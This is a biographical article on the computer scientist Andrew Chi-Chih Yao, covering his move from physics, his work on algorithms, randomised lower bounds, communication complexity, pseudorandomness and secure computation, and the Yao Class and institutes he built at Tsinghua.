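# Andrew Chi-Chih Yao: from physics and theoretical computer science to Tsinghua and AI safety

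## How did a physicist become a computer scientist?

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智), born in Shanghai on 24 December 1946, is a Chinese computer scientist and one of the founders of modern theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time, memory or communication it takes. He received the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on pseudorandom numbers, cryptography and communication complexity (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Andrew C. Yao*). He has worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2004. People who follow AI safety usually come across his name on public warnings about extreme risks from AI, including a 2024 paper in the journal *Science* that he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

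### Physics first

Yao meant to be a physicist, and he was one for a short while before he turned to computers. The story of the change comes mostly from the lecture he gave on receiving the Kyoto Prize, a Japanese award for science and the arts. His family left Shanghai soon after his birth, first for Hong Kong and then for Taiwan, where he grew up. *A Journey Through Computer Science* (Yao, 2022) describes a happy middle-class home with a traditional Chinese respect for learning. He liked mathematics, science and history, and he ranked Galileo and Newton with the brave figures in his history books because they had stood up for what they believed.

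In his third year of high school, Yao came across notes on relativity by the British astronomer Arthur Eddington. They start from the experimental fact that light always has the same speed and conclude that time cannot be the same for everyone. In a textbook illustration of the argument, a flash of light bounces between mirrors on the floor and ceiling of a moving train. A passenger sees the light go straight up and down, but someone on the platform sees it follow a longer, slanted path because the train is moving. If both must find the same speed for the light, they cannot agree on how long the trip took. The argument uses no advanced mathematics, yet it overturns a belief that everybody had taken for granted. Yao thought it more imaginative than anything in Sherlock Holmes.

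Yao entered National Taiwan University as a physics student in 1963. Richard Feynman's lectures to first-year students at Caltech came out in print not long after, and Yao read them. Feynman derived difficult ideas with elementary mathematics, and Yao says this was the first time he felt that he really understood quantum mechanics. Reading the lectures made him decide to continue in physics after college. He graduated in 1967, spent a year in military service and went to Harvard, where he earned a master's degree in 1969 and a doctorate in physics in 1972.

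Yao's supervisor at Harvard was Sheldon Glashow, a particle physicist who had helped to predict a new particle, the charm quark, and who later shared the 1979 Nobel Prize. In 1971 Yao published a short paper with Glashow and the physicist John Iliopoulos about the infinite quantities that spoil calculations in certain theories where the particles that carry forces have mass. Glashow also took him along on a sabbatical to Marseille that spring, and to a summer school in Sicily. Yao learned from him to be bold, to persist in what he believed and to enjoy life. He also learned that a physicist cares most about finding out the truth about physical reality, and insists less on precise mathematical argument. Yao says this lesson helped him a lot in theoretical computer science, even though the field consists largely of proofs.

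### The change of 1973

By 1973 Yao had a postdoctoral job in physics, and that year *Physical Review* published his paper with R. F. Sawyer on extremely dense matter. His wife, Frances Yao, was then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and she introduced him to algorithms, a word few people outside the field knew at the time.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every case of a problem and can be followed without further thought. Yao compares it to a cooking recipe. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, and theorists study how that number grows with the size of the input. In a printed directory of a million names in alphabetical order, finding a name by reading from the front may take a million steps. Repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain the name takes about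 20, because a million halved 20 times is less than one. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm, or log, of the size, and it appears throughout the subject.

The other half of the field concerns what algorithms cannot do. A lower bound is a proof that no method can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of some resource. For example, suppose that someone wants to find the largest of *n* different numbers and can only compare them two at a time. Keeping the larger number each time takes *n* − 1 comparisons. No method can use fewer, because every number except the largest must lose at least once to be ruled out, and each comparison has only one loser. Most lower bounds are far harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. Frances Yao's dissertation, which she completed in 1973, was about lower bounds for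 selecting the largest, the middle or some other ranked item from a list.

Yao was drawn to computer science by an early draft of the third volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, which was circulating among a limited number of readers. Its author, the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth, had included open research questions, and Yao "could not stop thinking" about them. He soon quit his postdoc to become a student again. His mother worried that he was throwing away years of work, but his wife fully supported the decision. C. L. Liu, a professor at the University of Illinois, agreed to take him on.

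According to a page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), Yao switched fields because he foresaw the changes that computer science would bring to the world. Yao's own account doesn't mention this. He says that he changed fields "by accident", and the details he gives (a spouse in the field, a draft that happened to be in circulation, an obsession with particular puzzles) fit an accident better than a forecast. He was looking back across almost fifty years, and may have remembered events as neater than they were. But an institution describing its own distinguished professor has more reason to prefer foresight to luck, so his first-hand account is the better source.

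He finished his second doctorate in 1975 after two years, which was "record time" according to the University of Illinois' *Andrew Chi-chih Yao* (2004). That year he and Knuth published a paper analysing an ancient method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal.

### Connecting a million nodes

The best example of Yao's work in those years is a three-page note, also from 1975, on the minimum spanning tree problem. Graham and Hell (1985), in *On the History of the Minimum Spanning Tree Problem*, explain the problem using cities and possible communication links between them, each with a cost. The task is to choose which links to build so that every city can reach every other at the lowest total cost. The answer never contains a loop, because one could remove a link from the loop, save its cost and still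 have every city connected. A connected network without loops is called a tree, and a tree that reaches every city is a spanning tree. Mathematicians write |V| for the number of cities, or nodes, and |E| for the number of possible links.

Otakar Borůvka, a Czech mathematician, published the first known solution in 1926, after friends at a power company asked him about the cheapest way to wire up southern Moravia. His method is simple enough to do by hand:

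1. Join every city to its nearest neighbour. This produces a number of separate clusters.
2. Join every cluster to the cluster nearest to it, by the shortest link between the two.
3. Repeat step 2 until a single piece remains.

It works because the shortest link leading out of a cluster always belongs in the best network, assuming no two links have the same length. If a network omits that link, adding it creates a loop, which must also leave the cluster by a second, longer link. Removing the longer link keeps the network connected and makes it shorter than the original, so the original was not the best.

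Each round at least halves the number of clusters, because every cluster merges with at least one other, so a network of a million nodes needs at most about 20 rounds. In a straightforward version, each round goes through the whole list of links again to find the shortest ones. The running time is therefore O(|E| log |V|), which means at most some fixed multiple of |E| log |V|.

Yao reduced this to O(|E| log log |V|). Most of the work in the straightforward version is repeated inspection of long links that have no chance of being the shortest. To avoid this, his algorithm first divides the links at each node into about log |V| piles, with the shortest links in the first pile, the next shortest in the second and so on, without sorting the links inside a pile. Each round then needs to search, at each node, only the first pile that still has a link leading out of the cluster. When all the links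 in a pile turn out to lead back inside, the algorithm discards that pile permanently.

The preparation had to take less time than it saved, so Yao used a 1973 method for finding the middle item of an unsorted list in time proportional to the list's length. His algorithm splits the links at the middle, then splits each half at its middle, and so on. Each level of splitting takes roughly one pass over the links and doubles the number of piles, so getting log |V| piles takes log log |V| levels. For a million nodes, log |V| is about 20, and the log of 20 is about 4.3. The 20 rounds that follow take less time. Each searches only about a twentieth of the links, so together they add about one more pass, and discarding links adds at most another.

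| Network | log \|V\| | log log \|V\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million nodes | about 20 | about 4.3 |
| 1 billion nodes | about 30 | about 4.9 |

With ten million links among the million nodes, the two formulas give 200 million and 43 million. But the O notation hides fixed multiples, and the method for finding middle items has a large one, so a program using Yao's algorithm would not necessarily run nearly five times faster. Graham and Hell note that David Cheriton and Robert Tarjan soon found algorithms with the same bound that don't use this method, and call them more practical than Yao's. Yao's note showed that the factor of log |V| was avoidable.

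That left open how much further the running time could be reduced. The obvious lower bound is |E|, because any link an algorithm skips could be the cheapest. Other researchers later shrank the extra factor until it was practically constant, and found a method that reaches |E| by making random choices, but for decades nobody found one that does so without randomness. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), presented one in November 2026. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas.

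### From MIT to Princeton

Yao was an assistant professor of mathematics at MIT from September 1975 to August 1976. He was then an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford until August 1981, where he was a colleague of Donald Knuth, whose draft had drawn him into the field. He became a full professor at Berkeley in September 1981 and returned to Stanford as a professor in October 1982. In July 1986 he moved to Princeton, where he held a named chair in engineering and applied science until June 2004. These dates come from his CV, Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*.

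The same CV lists some sixty papers from 1975 to 1986, several of them with Frances Yao. The early ones mostly take up existing questions, often of the kind that Knuth had posed, such as how to store a table, how to pack bins, or how well a given sorting method performs. More of the later papers concern limits on how efficiently a problem can be solved. A 1981 paper gives a lower bound for finding the convex hull of a set of points (the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them), and 1982 and 1983 each have a paper with "lower bounds" in the title. Yao himself says that he began by solving open problems and, not long after graduating, became more interested in building new frameworks and theories.

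Yao thinks that physics prepared him for computer science, and that "starting on the wrong foot" may not have been a disadvantage. When he took up quantum computing, about thirty years after first reading Feynman, he still found Feynman's explanation of quantum phenomena the most useful. More generally, he says, relativity and quantum mechanics had shown him what a good theory looks like, which helped once he had to construct theories himself.

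He also credits physics with his practical attitude to method, in which the aim is to solve the problem at hand, whether by using a known technique, learning a new one or inventing one. The spanning tree note, for example, combines a procedure developed for the electrification of Moravia with a way of finding medians that others had published two years earlier.

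## What work won him the Turing Award?

According to Tsinghua University's *Turing Award goes to Professor Yao* (2001), the citation from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lists the "complexity-based theory of pseudorandom number generation", cryptography and communication complexity. Yao published his main papers on these subjects between 1979 and 1982, while he was at Stanford and Berkeley. The list doesn't include a 1977 result that Yao says holds a special place in his heart, because it was his first real chance to formulate a question of his own.

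### The limits of randomised algorithms

In the mid-1970s researchers became interested in randomised algorithms, procedures that make some of their choices by chance. In Yao's recipe analogy, the cook tosses a coin to decide whether to add two spoonfuls of salt or a cup of red wine. Some of these algorithms worked extremely well, but researchers did not know how to analyse their limits. Yao asked whether randomised algorithms were better than the traditional approach of studying what the data usually look like and tailoring a fixed algorithm to them.

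He found that the two approaches meet at their limit. The expected cost of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) on the hardest distribution of inputs. This is now known as Yao's principle. As a formula:

min over *R* of max over *x* of cost(*R*, *x*) = max over *D* of min over *A* of cost(*A*, *D*)

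Here *R* is a randomised algorithm, *x* an input, *D* a probability distribution over inputs and *A* a deterministic algorithm. Both costs are averages, taken over *R*'s coin tosses on the left and over inputs drawn from *D* on the right.

Suppose that one of *n* closed boxes holds a prize, and we count the boxes someone opens to find it. Anyone who always uses the same order may have to open all *n*. Someone who picks the order at random will open (*n* + 1)/2 on average, wherever the prize is. With four boxes, that is 2.5. Now suppose the prize is put in a random box. Every fixed order then takes 1, 2, 3 or 4 openings with equal probability, which also averages 2.5, and opening a box twice only adds to the count. Choosing among orders at random cannot lower that average, so no randomised algorithm can guarantee better than 2.5.

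This direction of the principle has a simple proof. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. If every deterministic algorithm opens at least 2.5 boxes on average when the prize is placed at random, so does the randomised algorithm. There must then be at least one box where hiding the prize makes the randomised algorithm open 2.5 or more boxes on average.

The other direction comes from a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928 about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players may choose their moves at random, neither does worse by announcing its probabilities first. Yao treated the algorithm as one player and its input as the other. So for any finite set of algorithms and inputs, some distribution of the inputs is hard enough to give the exact limit, although a researcher still has to find it.

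The principle lets people prove lower bounds for randomised algorithms by analysing only deterministic ones. Goel (2017), for example, applies it in *Lecture 3* to tests of whether a list of *n* numbers is sorted. Even a randomised test that only has to detect lists far from sorted needs a number of look-ups that grows at least as fast as log *n*.

### How much do two computers have to tell each other?

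By the late 1970s computing was starting to move from single mainframes to networks, where sending data is often the bottleneck. In 1979 Yao proposed a way to study communication by itself. In his model, Alice has an *n*-bit number *x*, Bob has an *n*-bit number *y*, and they want to compute something that depends on both. The communication complexity of the task is the least number of bits they must exchange in the worst case, no matter how much calculation each does alone.

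Some tasks need very little communication. To find out whether *x* + *y* is odd or even, each person says whether their own number is odd or even, which takes two bits in total, however long the numbers are.

Alice and Bob can test whether *x* and *y* are equal by having Alice send her whole number, which takes *n* bits. Without randomness, no method is guaranteed to take fewer. The proof uses the 2ⁿ cases in which the two numbers are equal. Suppose that two of these cases, say both holding 01 and both holding 10, produced exactly the same conversation. If Alice instead held 01 and Bob held 10, that same conversation would occur again, because each bit a person sends depends only on their own number and what they have heard so far. Alice would act as if both held 01 and Bob as if both held 10, so they would wrongly conclude that their numbers are equal.

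So all 2ⁿ equal pairs need different conversations, which takes at least *n* bits. For example, one bit cannot distinguish the four equal pairs of two-bit numbers. The same argument shows that finding out whether *x* is greater than *y* also takes at least *n* bits.

Randomness lets Alice and Bob check whether their files match while sending far fewer bits, if they can accept a small chance of error. Say each file has a million bits and a 1% chance of error is acceptable. Alice treats her file as one huge number, divides it by a prime picked at random from the first 100 million primes, and sends Bob the prime and the remainder. Bob divides his own number by the same prime and compares the remainders. If the files differ, the remainders match only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has fewer than a million prime factors, so the chance of a false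 match is below 1%. The prime and the remainder each fit in 31 bits, so Alice sends 62 bits instead of a million.

Most functions are harder to analyse than these, and Yao says a proof for a particular one usually takes quite deep mathematics. Researchers have since used the theory in areas from chip design to data streaming, where a program has to process data as it arrives without storing all of it.

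### When is a number random enough?

Computers need random bits for secret keys and randomised algorithms, but true randomness is slow to collect. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Programmers used to judge generators by statistical tests, such as whether 0 and 1 come up equally often, but these tests aren't enough for cryptography. One classic generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after a division. With well-chosen constants the output looks well mixed, but an opponent who sees enough of it can work out the rest.

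Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, proposed a stricter standard, which they had first presented in 1982. Nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to look at the bits so far and guess the next one noticeably better than by tossing a coin. They used a bet on a coin already spinning in the air to show that randomness depends on the resources of the person guessing. The outcome is already settled, but a person with a pocket calculator will still win only half the time. Someone whose computer could photograph the coin and calculate its motion might win 51% of the time.

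In the same year, Yao (1982) set out a new theory of information in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*. It counts only the information that a feasible computation can extract. By this standard, a generator is good if no efficient test can distinguish its output from true randomness. Nobody can check every test, including those not yet invented, but Yao proved that a generator will pass all the efficient ones if no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit.

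The proof uses a hybrid argument, which Stanford University's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives in full. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 bits and some test can detect it, accepting the generator's strings 60% of the time and truly random strings 50% of the time. The test's advantage is the difference, 0.1.

1. Consider 1,001 kinds of string. The first is completely random. The second takes its first bit from the generator and the rest at random, the third takes its first two bits from the generator, and so on until the last kind comes entirely from the generator.
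2. Between the first kind and the last, the test's acceptance rate rises by 0.1. There are 1,000 steps, so at least one step raises it by 0.0001 or more.
3. The two kinds of string on either side of that step differ in one position. In one kind the bit there is random, and in the other it comes from the generator.
4. To predict the bit in that position, take the generator's earlier bits, add a random guess for the next one, fill up the string with random bits and run the test. If the test accepts, keep the guess. If not, predict the opposite.

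This predictor is right with probability at least 0.5001. So if no efficient algorithm can predict any bit that well, no efficient test can have an advantage of 0.1.

Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, traces the hybrid argument to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, not to Yao. But Blum and Micali credit Yao with the theorem, and with being the first to see the importance of a detail in their work. They had originally summarised their result as ruling out predictors with some fixed advantage over chance. That is not enough for the hybrid argument, which divides the test's advantage by the length of the string. For a string of a million bits, a test with an advantage of 0.1 yields a predictor that beats chance by only one in ten million, so the generator has to resist predictors that weak.

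The remaining problem is to find a generator with unpredictable bits. Blum and Micali based theirs on the discrete logarithm problem. The powers of 3, divided by 7, leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. With so short a list, it is easy to see that the remainder 6 comes from the third power. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits instead of 7, no known method can efficiently find the power from the remainder on an ordinary computer. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could predict their generator's bits could also solve this problem. Yao found generators based on other problems, including splitting a large number into its prime factors.

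These proofs all depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a certain problem has no efficient solution. The minimal assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldreich explains that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and that proving that either exists would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in the field. The only justification he can offer for the assumption is that hundreds or thousands of researchers believe it. He still thinks it is a great advance to replace a new, doubtful assumption with a simple one that many people have examined.

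### The millionaires' problem

In his 1982 paper *Protocols for Secure Computations*, Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. This is impossible under the definition of secrecy that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s, which requires that a message reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power.

To see why, suppose Alice and Bob each have either one or two million, and want to know whether Bob is richer. If Alice has two, the answer is no whatever Bob has, so the conversation must be the same in both cases to keep his fortune private. If Bob has one, the answer is no whatever Alice has, and the conversation must not depend on her fortune either. Therefore they have the same conversation when both have one million as when both have two. As in the proof about equal numbers, they must then also have that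 conversation when Alice has one and Bob has two, and they get the wrong answer in the only case in which Bob is richer. Tossing coins doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to the probability of each conversation.

Yao avoided this problem by requiring only that neither party can learn anything more in a reasonable amount of computing time. His paper gives a solution for the case where Alice's fortune, *i*, and Bob's, *j*, are both between one and ten million. Alice has a public function that anyone can use to encrypt a number but only she can reverse.

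1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, locks it to get *k*, and sends Alice *k* − *j* + 1.
2. Alice unlocks the number she receives and the nine numbers after it. The result in position *j* is *x*, but all ten look random to her, so she cannot tell which one Bob chose.
3. She divides each result by a random prime and keeps the remainders. She leaves the first *i* remainders as they are, adds 1 to the others, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
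4. Bob looks at position *j*. If the number there matches the remainder of *x*, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it is 1 too large, he is richer. He tells Alice the result.

If Alice has five million and Bob seven, she adds 1 to the numbers in positions six to ten. Bob finds that the number in position seven is off by one, so he knows that he is richer. He could learn more from the other nine numbers only by guessing what Alice had unlocked and checking his guesses with her public function, but with numbers of a realistic size he would almost certainly never guess right.

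The list needs one entry for every possible fortune, so this protocol is impractical for large ranges. Yao also stated a general theorem that two people can compute any function privately by exchanging a number of bits roughly proportional to the size of a circuit that computes the function. He suggested uses such as voting secretly, searching a database privately, and negotiating over a house without either side learning the other's tactics.

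He also described the limits of private computation. For most functions of two *n*-bit numbers, two people need to exchange at most *n* bits without privacy, but more than 2 to the power *n*/2 with it, which is about a million when *n* is 40. And when two people want to swap secrets of a certain kind, under any protocol one of them can get the other's secret while keeping their own at least half the time.

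### Garbled circuits

The best-known general method for such private computations is the garbled circuit. Any computation on bits can be broken down into simple gates, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. In *A Proof of Security of Yao’s Protocol for Two-Party Computation* (2006), Lindell and Pinkas compare a garbled gate to a set of boxes with two padlocks each. A single AND gate, for example, could take one input bit from Alice and one from Bob.

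Alice makes two random keys for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Her input wire has keys A0 and A1, Bob's has B0 and B1, and the output wire has C0 and C1. She then prepares four encrypted rows:

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Keys that open the row | Key inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0 and B0 | C0 |
| 0 | 1 | A0 and B1 | C0 |
| 1 | 0 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| 1 | 1 | A1 and B1 | C1 |

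The exchange goes like this:

1. Alice shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to Bob, without the labels.
2. She sends the key for her own bit. It is just a random string, so Bob cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
3. Bob gets the key for his bit by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which he receives one of Alice's two keys and she does not find out which.
4. With one key for each input, Bob can open exactly one row. If Alice's bit is 1 and his is 0, he opens the row locked with A1 and B0 and finds C0.
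5. Alice has told him which output key means 0 and which means 1, so he reads off 0 and tells her.

In this example Bob learns nothing about Alice's bit, because the answer would be 0 either way. If his bit were 1, the answer would reveal hers, and no method can hide what follows from the answer.

In a larger circuit, the key that Bob finds inside one gate helps to open the next, and only the final keys have a published meaning. Comparing two numbers takes a few gates for each binary digit. Thirty digits are enough for fortunes of up to a billion, whereas the 1982 protocol would need a list of a billion entries. This basic version protects the two parties even if each studies every message afterwards, but only if both follow the rules. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson later extended secure computation to many parties and to participants who cheat.

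Yao's garbled circuits method does not appear in either of the papers often cited for it, from 1982 and 1986. The 1982 paper describes the list protocol in detail but only states the general theorem. Hoang (2013), in *Foundations of Garbled Circuits*, found only a hint of the technique in the 1986 paper. Yao explained it in talks, and according to Snyder, he first did so publicly at the presentation of the 1986 paper. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave the first written account and credited Yao. The name came from a later paper by Donald Beaver, Micali and Phillip Rogaway.

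It is less clear when Yao had the idea. In his Kyoto lecture he mentions it together with his 1982 papers. Hoang also reports the cryptographer Yuval Ishai's recollection that Yao had already thought of it in 1982 but lacked the language to write it down clearly. This account is plausible but second-hand, and 1986 is the safer date for the method's first public appearance. Some twenty years later, Lindell and Pinkas published what they believed was the first explicit proof of its security.

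### Later uses and other prizes

Secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data, was long purely theoretical. By 2013 Hoang's software could evaluate a garbled gate in about 7 billionths of a second, so a circuit of 100 million gates would take less than a second. Sending the circuit is a bigger obstacle. With 16-byte keys, each gate's four-row table takes up at least 64 bytes, so the whole circuit takes up at least 6.4 gigabytes, although later techniques shrink the tables. In 2021 Yao called the technology "nearly feasible" and mentioned work on financial services, data trading and joint drug discovery.

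Yao also developed the Dolev–Yao model with Danny Dolev. It is a standard way to analyse security protocols, and assumes that an attacker controls the whole network but cannot break the encryption. In 1993 he extended communication complexity to parties who exchange quantum bits. According to the Kyoto Prize citation, this work made it possible to measure the performance of quantum computing.

The University of Illinois lists two major prizes that Yao won before the Turing Award: the George Pólya Prize from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics in 1987, and the Donald E. Knuth Prize from the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 1996. He won the Kyoto Prize in 2021, when he had been at Tsinghua for 17 years.

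## Why did he move to Tsinghua, and what did he build there?

Yao gave up his chair at Princeton in June 2004 and started at Tsinghua that September, aged 57. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Chen Ning Yang, who had recently begun lecturing at Tsinghua, had first approached him in 2003.

### His reasons for leaving Princeton

Yao's most practical stated reason for moving was that Tsinghua let him do things an American university would not. He told *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, in an article his institute reposted as *Tsinghua University's China* (2009), that he had free rein over everything from research topics to staff. For example, he could pick an elite class of 20 students and teach them at an accelerated pace, which he could not have done at Princeton. Tsinghua's leaders wanted to catch up with the rest of the world and didn't much mind which subject they started with. This suited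 a theorist, since theory was poorly funded in the United States and had not been a priority in China either.

He has talked about the students just as often. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, he told the state news agency Xinhua that the chance to teach young Chinese people made the move "not a difficult decision". In CGTN's *Back in the forefront*, an interview for Tsinghua's 110th anniversary, he said computer science teaching in China had been somewhat behind the times in 2004, and he thought it would be a shame if the country's most talented students missed an up-to-date education.

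Official Chinese accounts give patriotism as the main reason for Yao's move. A profile by Khor on Tsinghua's website attributes it to his "affection for China and his fearless spirit", and says he gave up a comfortable life abroad to return to his motherland. Guangzhou Cankao's *95岁诺奖得主弃美国籍,还劝回两位大师!* (2017), an article defending Yang against charges of being unpatriotic, says Yang persuaded Yao through personal ties. It also says Tsinghua built houses for Yang, Yao and the applied mathematician Lin Chia-Chiao.

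Yao's own account is consistent with this. Around the time of the move, The New York Times reported that he had not hesitated and that he felt he could contribute to his "fast-rising homeland". But patriotism alone doesn't account for the freedom and money Tsinghua offered him. He told the *Chronicle* that he wanted his own students to decide about staying in China "rationally, and not because of their patriotism". His own decision seems to have rested on both his care for China and Tsinghua's very good offer.

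### Starting with theory

Yao's plan for Tsinghua drew on what he had seen at Princeton. According to Tsinghua University's *Prof. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* (2008), he said in a July 2008 talk that Princeton had opened a computer science department in 1985 with nine professors, five of them theorists. Outsiders thought the balance odd, but by 1993 the department ranked sixth in a national assessment. Yao concluded that a department can become excellent by first becoming excellent at one thing. Tsinghua already had good results in databases, networks and AI but had not fully developed theory, so he started with theory.

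Yao first brought in ten professors from abroad to supervise graduate students with him. The students were bright, but they needed a year to eighteen months to learn the basic theory before they could do research. Yao decided he had to start with undergraduates.

### How the Yao Class works

Yao founded the Yao Class (姚班), a small, selective undergraduate programme in computer science. Tsinghua's guides for applicants give the founding year as 2005, while the report of his 2008 talk gives 2006 and calls the programme the Microsoft Special Pilot CS Class. Lou Tiancheng, one of the first students, joined after more than a year in the ordinary computer science department, which may explain the different dates.

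In Tsinghua University's *Andrew Yao* (2008), a report of another talk, Yao said the class admitted 30 first-year students a year. According to Tsinghua University's *2024年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南* (2024), a guide for applicants, 587 people had graduated in 16 groups, or about 37 a year. The class recruits mainly through school science olympiads and a second selection among students Tsinghua has already admitted.

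It has also held its own competition for school-leavers, which had 25 places in 2019, according to Tsinghua University's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019). Candidates had three days to apply after the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. A panel read the applications and invited the best candidates to the campus for written tests and interviews. Those who passed still needed a gaokao score high enough for Tsinghua.

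Yao's main change to the curriculum was to shorten it. Wu Yi, who entered in 2010, recalls in the 2019 guide that Yao cut many dull or pointless courses, reduced the number of credits, and made the remaining courses harder. Students had more time to think about difficult problems and could join a research project earlier than students in other departments. Danqi Chen, who entered in 2008, found the theory courses about as hard as graduate courses abroad. These testimonials come from a recruitment brochure, so they are all positive, but they agree on the details.

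At first there were ten core courses. Yao taught four of them himself, without a textbook, and wrote the homework. By 2019 there were 25 courses in English. All the core specialist courses are still taught in English so that students get used to working internationally from the start. Yao expects them to answer questions on the spot and to challenge him. According to the South China Morning Post, he may treat the class to KFC or Pizza Hut when someone solves a particularly hard problem.

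The first two years cover the foundations, and the last two combine specialist courses with research. The class has three tracks: computer science, AI and quantum information. Tsinghua University's *计算机科学与技术专业（计算机科学实验班）本科培养方案* requires 151 credits for a degree, with 47 for general education, 69 for courses in the subject and 35 for practical work. In 2019 every third-year student spent a semester at a university abroad, and some fourth-years did research at places such as MIT and Harvard. By December 2023 students had published 485 papers as undergraduates.

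### Where the graduates went

Most graduates go on to further study. By the 2024 guide's incomplete count, 36 graduates teach at universities, nearly 20 of them in mainland China or Hong Kong. Those in the United States include Danqi Chen at Princeton, Tengyu Ma and Jiajun Wu at Stanford, and Rong Ge at Duke. Wu Yi returned to Tsinghua after a doctorate at Berkeley.

Others started companies. Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded Megvii, best known for face recognition, and Lou Tiancheng co-founded the self-driving company Pony.ai. The South China Morning Post puts the peak value of start-ups by Yao's former students at more than US$12 billion. The former students also help one another. Lou and Tang advised Hu Yuanming, a 2017 graduate, when he founded the computer graphics company Taichi Graphics. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes the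 university as a whole as one of the main contributors to the country's boom in AI talent.

It is hard to tell how much the class contributed to this success. The class admits a few dozen of the best students in a country of 1.4 billion people, many of them olympiad competitors, and they would probably have done well elsewhere. Tsinghua does not publish a comparison with similar students who were not admitted.

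Some people in China complain that top universities train people who then leave for the West. Yao acknowledged in 2008 that most talented computer science students wanted to go to the United States after graduating. He set out to make Chinese graduate study good enough to compete. That year he started a "pre-research class" for undergraduates who intended to stay, with eight first-years and three second-years. When CGTN raised the complaint in 2021, he replied that the quality of the people coming back had risen greatly during his time at Tsinghua.

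There are figures on both sides of this argument, but none are specific to the Yao Class. Yicai's *Tsinghua Confirms Most Chinese Alumni Want to Work in China* reports that the university denied a rumour that 80% of its graduates move abroad. Tsinghua said that only 8% of its latest graduates, and nearly 16% of those with bachelor's degrees, had gone abroad for further study, and that most alumni who left in the past 20 years had returned. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked a group of Chinese AI researchers at American institutions and found that 87 of them, the vast majority, were still at American institutions six years later.

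Both can be true, because Tsinghua counted everyone from engineers to lawyers, while Carnegie followed AI researchers already in the United States. The Yao Class is more like the Carnegie group. Of the ten academics profiled in the 2024 guide, six work in the United States and four in China, including Li Shi, who left a post at the University at Buffalo for Nanjing University.

The other complaint is about selectivity. After the July 2008 talk, a student asked what Yao's programme offered to ordinary students at Tsinghua. He answered that the class was an experiment, that not every experiment succeeds, and that the results would take several years to see. This was honest but didn't answer the question. The class has since shared some of its teaching, for example at a summer school in 2025, according to the website of Yao's quantum centre at Tsinghua. But the 43 participants were outstanding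 undergraduates from Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### From a theory centre to a College of AI

In 2007 Yao founded the Institute for Theoretical Computer Science, which he directed, to give his students somewhere to do research. According to Tsinghua's own report, Stephen Cook, who won the Turing Award in 1982, said in 2007 that he had not expected China to compete in the field but now saw a competitor. The institute still had trouble attracting senior professors from abroad, so Yao recruited young researchers on temporary fellowships. In 2009 the institute's 11 fellows mentored 30 graduate students and 120 undergraduates in what he called a "big-brother system". The fellows lacked experience and usually left when their terms ended, so he hoped eventually to hire his own graduates.

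At the end of 2010 Tsinghua created the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which absorbed the theory institute. Yao has been its dean since January 2011. IIIS runs the Yao Class, and by 2019 its recent hires in AI included three people it had trained. It also includes the Center for Quantum Information, which Yao founded in 2011 and which builds quantum hardware and studies the theory. Deng Dongling's group at IIIS and colleagues in Hangzhou recently used a superconducting chip with about a hundred quantum bits to create a state at the edges of a quantum system. Heat usually destroys such states, but this one stays stable at temperatures above absolute zero.

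AI now takes up a large part of the institute's work. Tsinghua University's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, has 40 pages on AI, ahead of those on quantum information and computer science. Fourteen of the AI pages are about robotics. In one project, Chen Jianyu's group trained a model to predict how a video of a robot at work will continue, then used the model's internal representation of what comes next to choose the robot's movements. Two pages cover 人工智能安全, which can mean AI safety or AI security.

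In 2019 Yao founded the Zhi Class (智班), a separate undergraduate class for AI with 25 places, and became its chief professor. He argued in the 2019 guide that treating AI as just a part of computer science undervalues it, because it also involves philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and sociology. Students began with mathematics, computer science and AI, and later did joint projects with other disciplines. Yao taught the course on mathematics for AI himself. He also set up a class for quantum information in 2021. Since August 2022 the Yao Class has covered computer science, AI and quantum information through its tracks.

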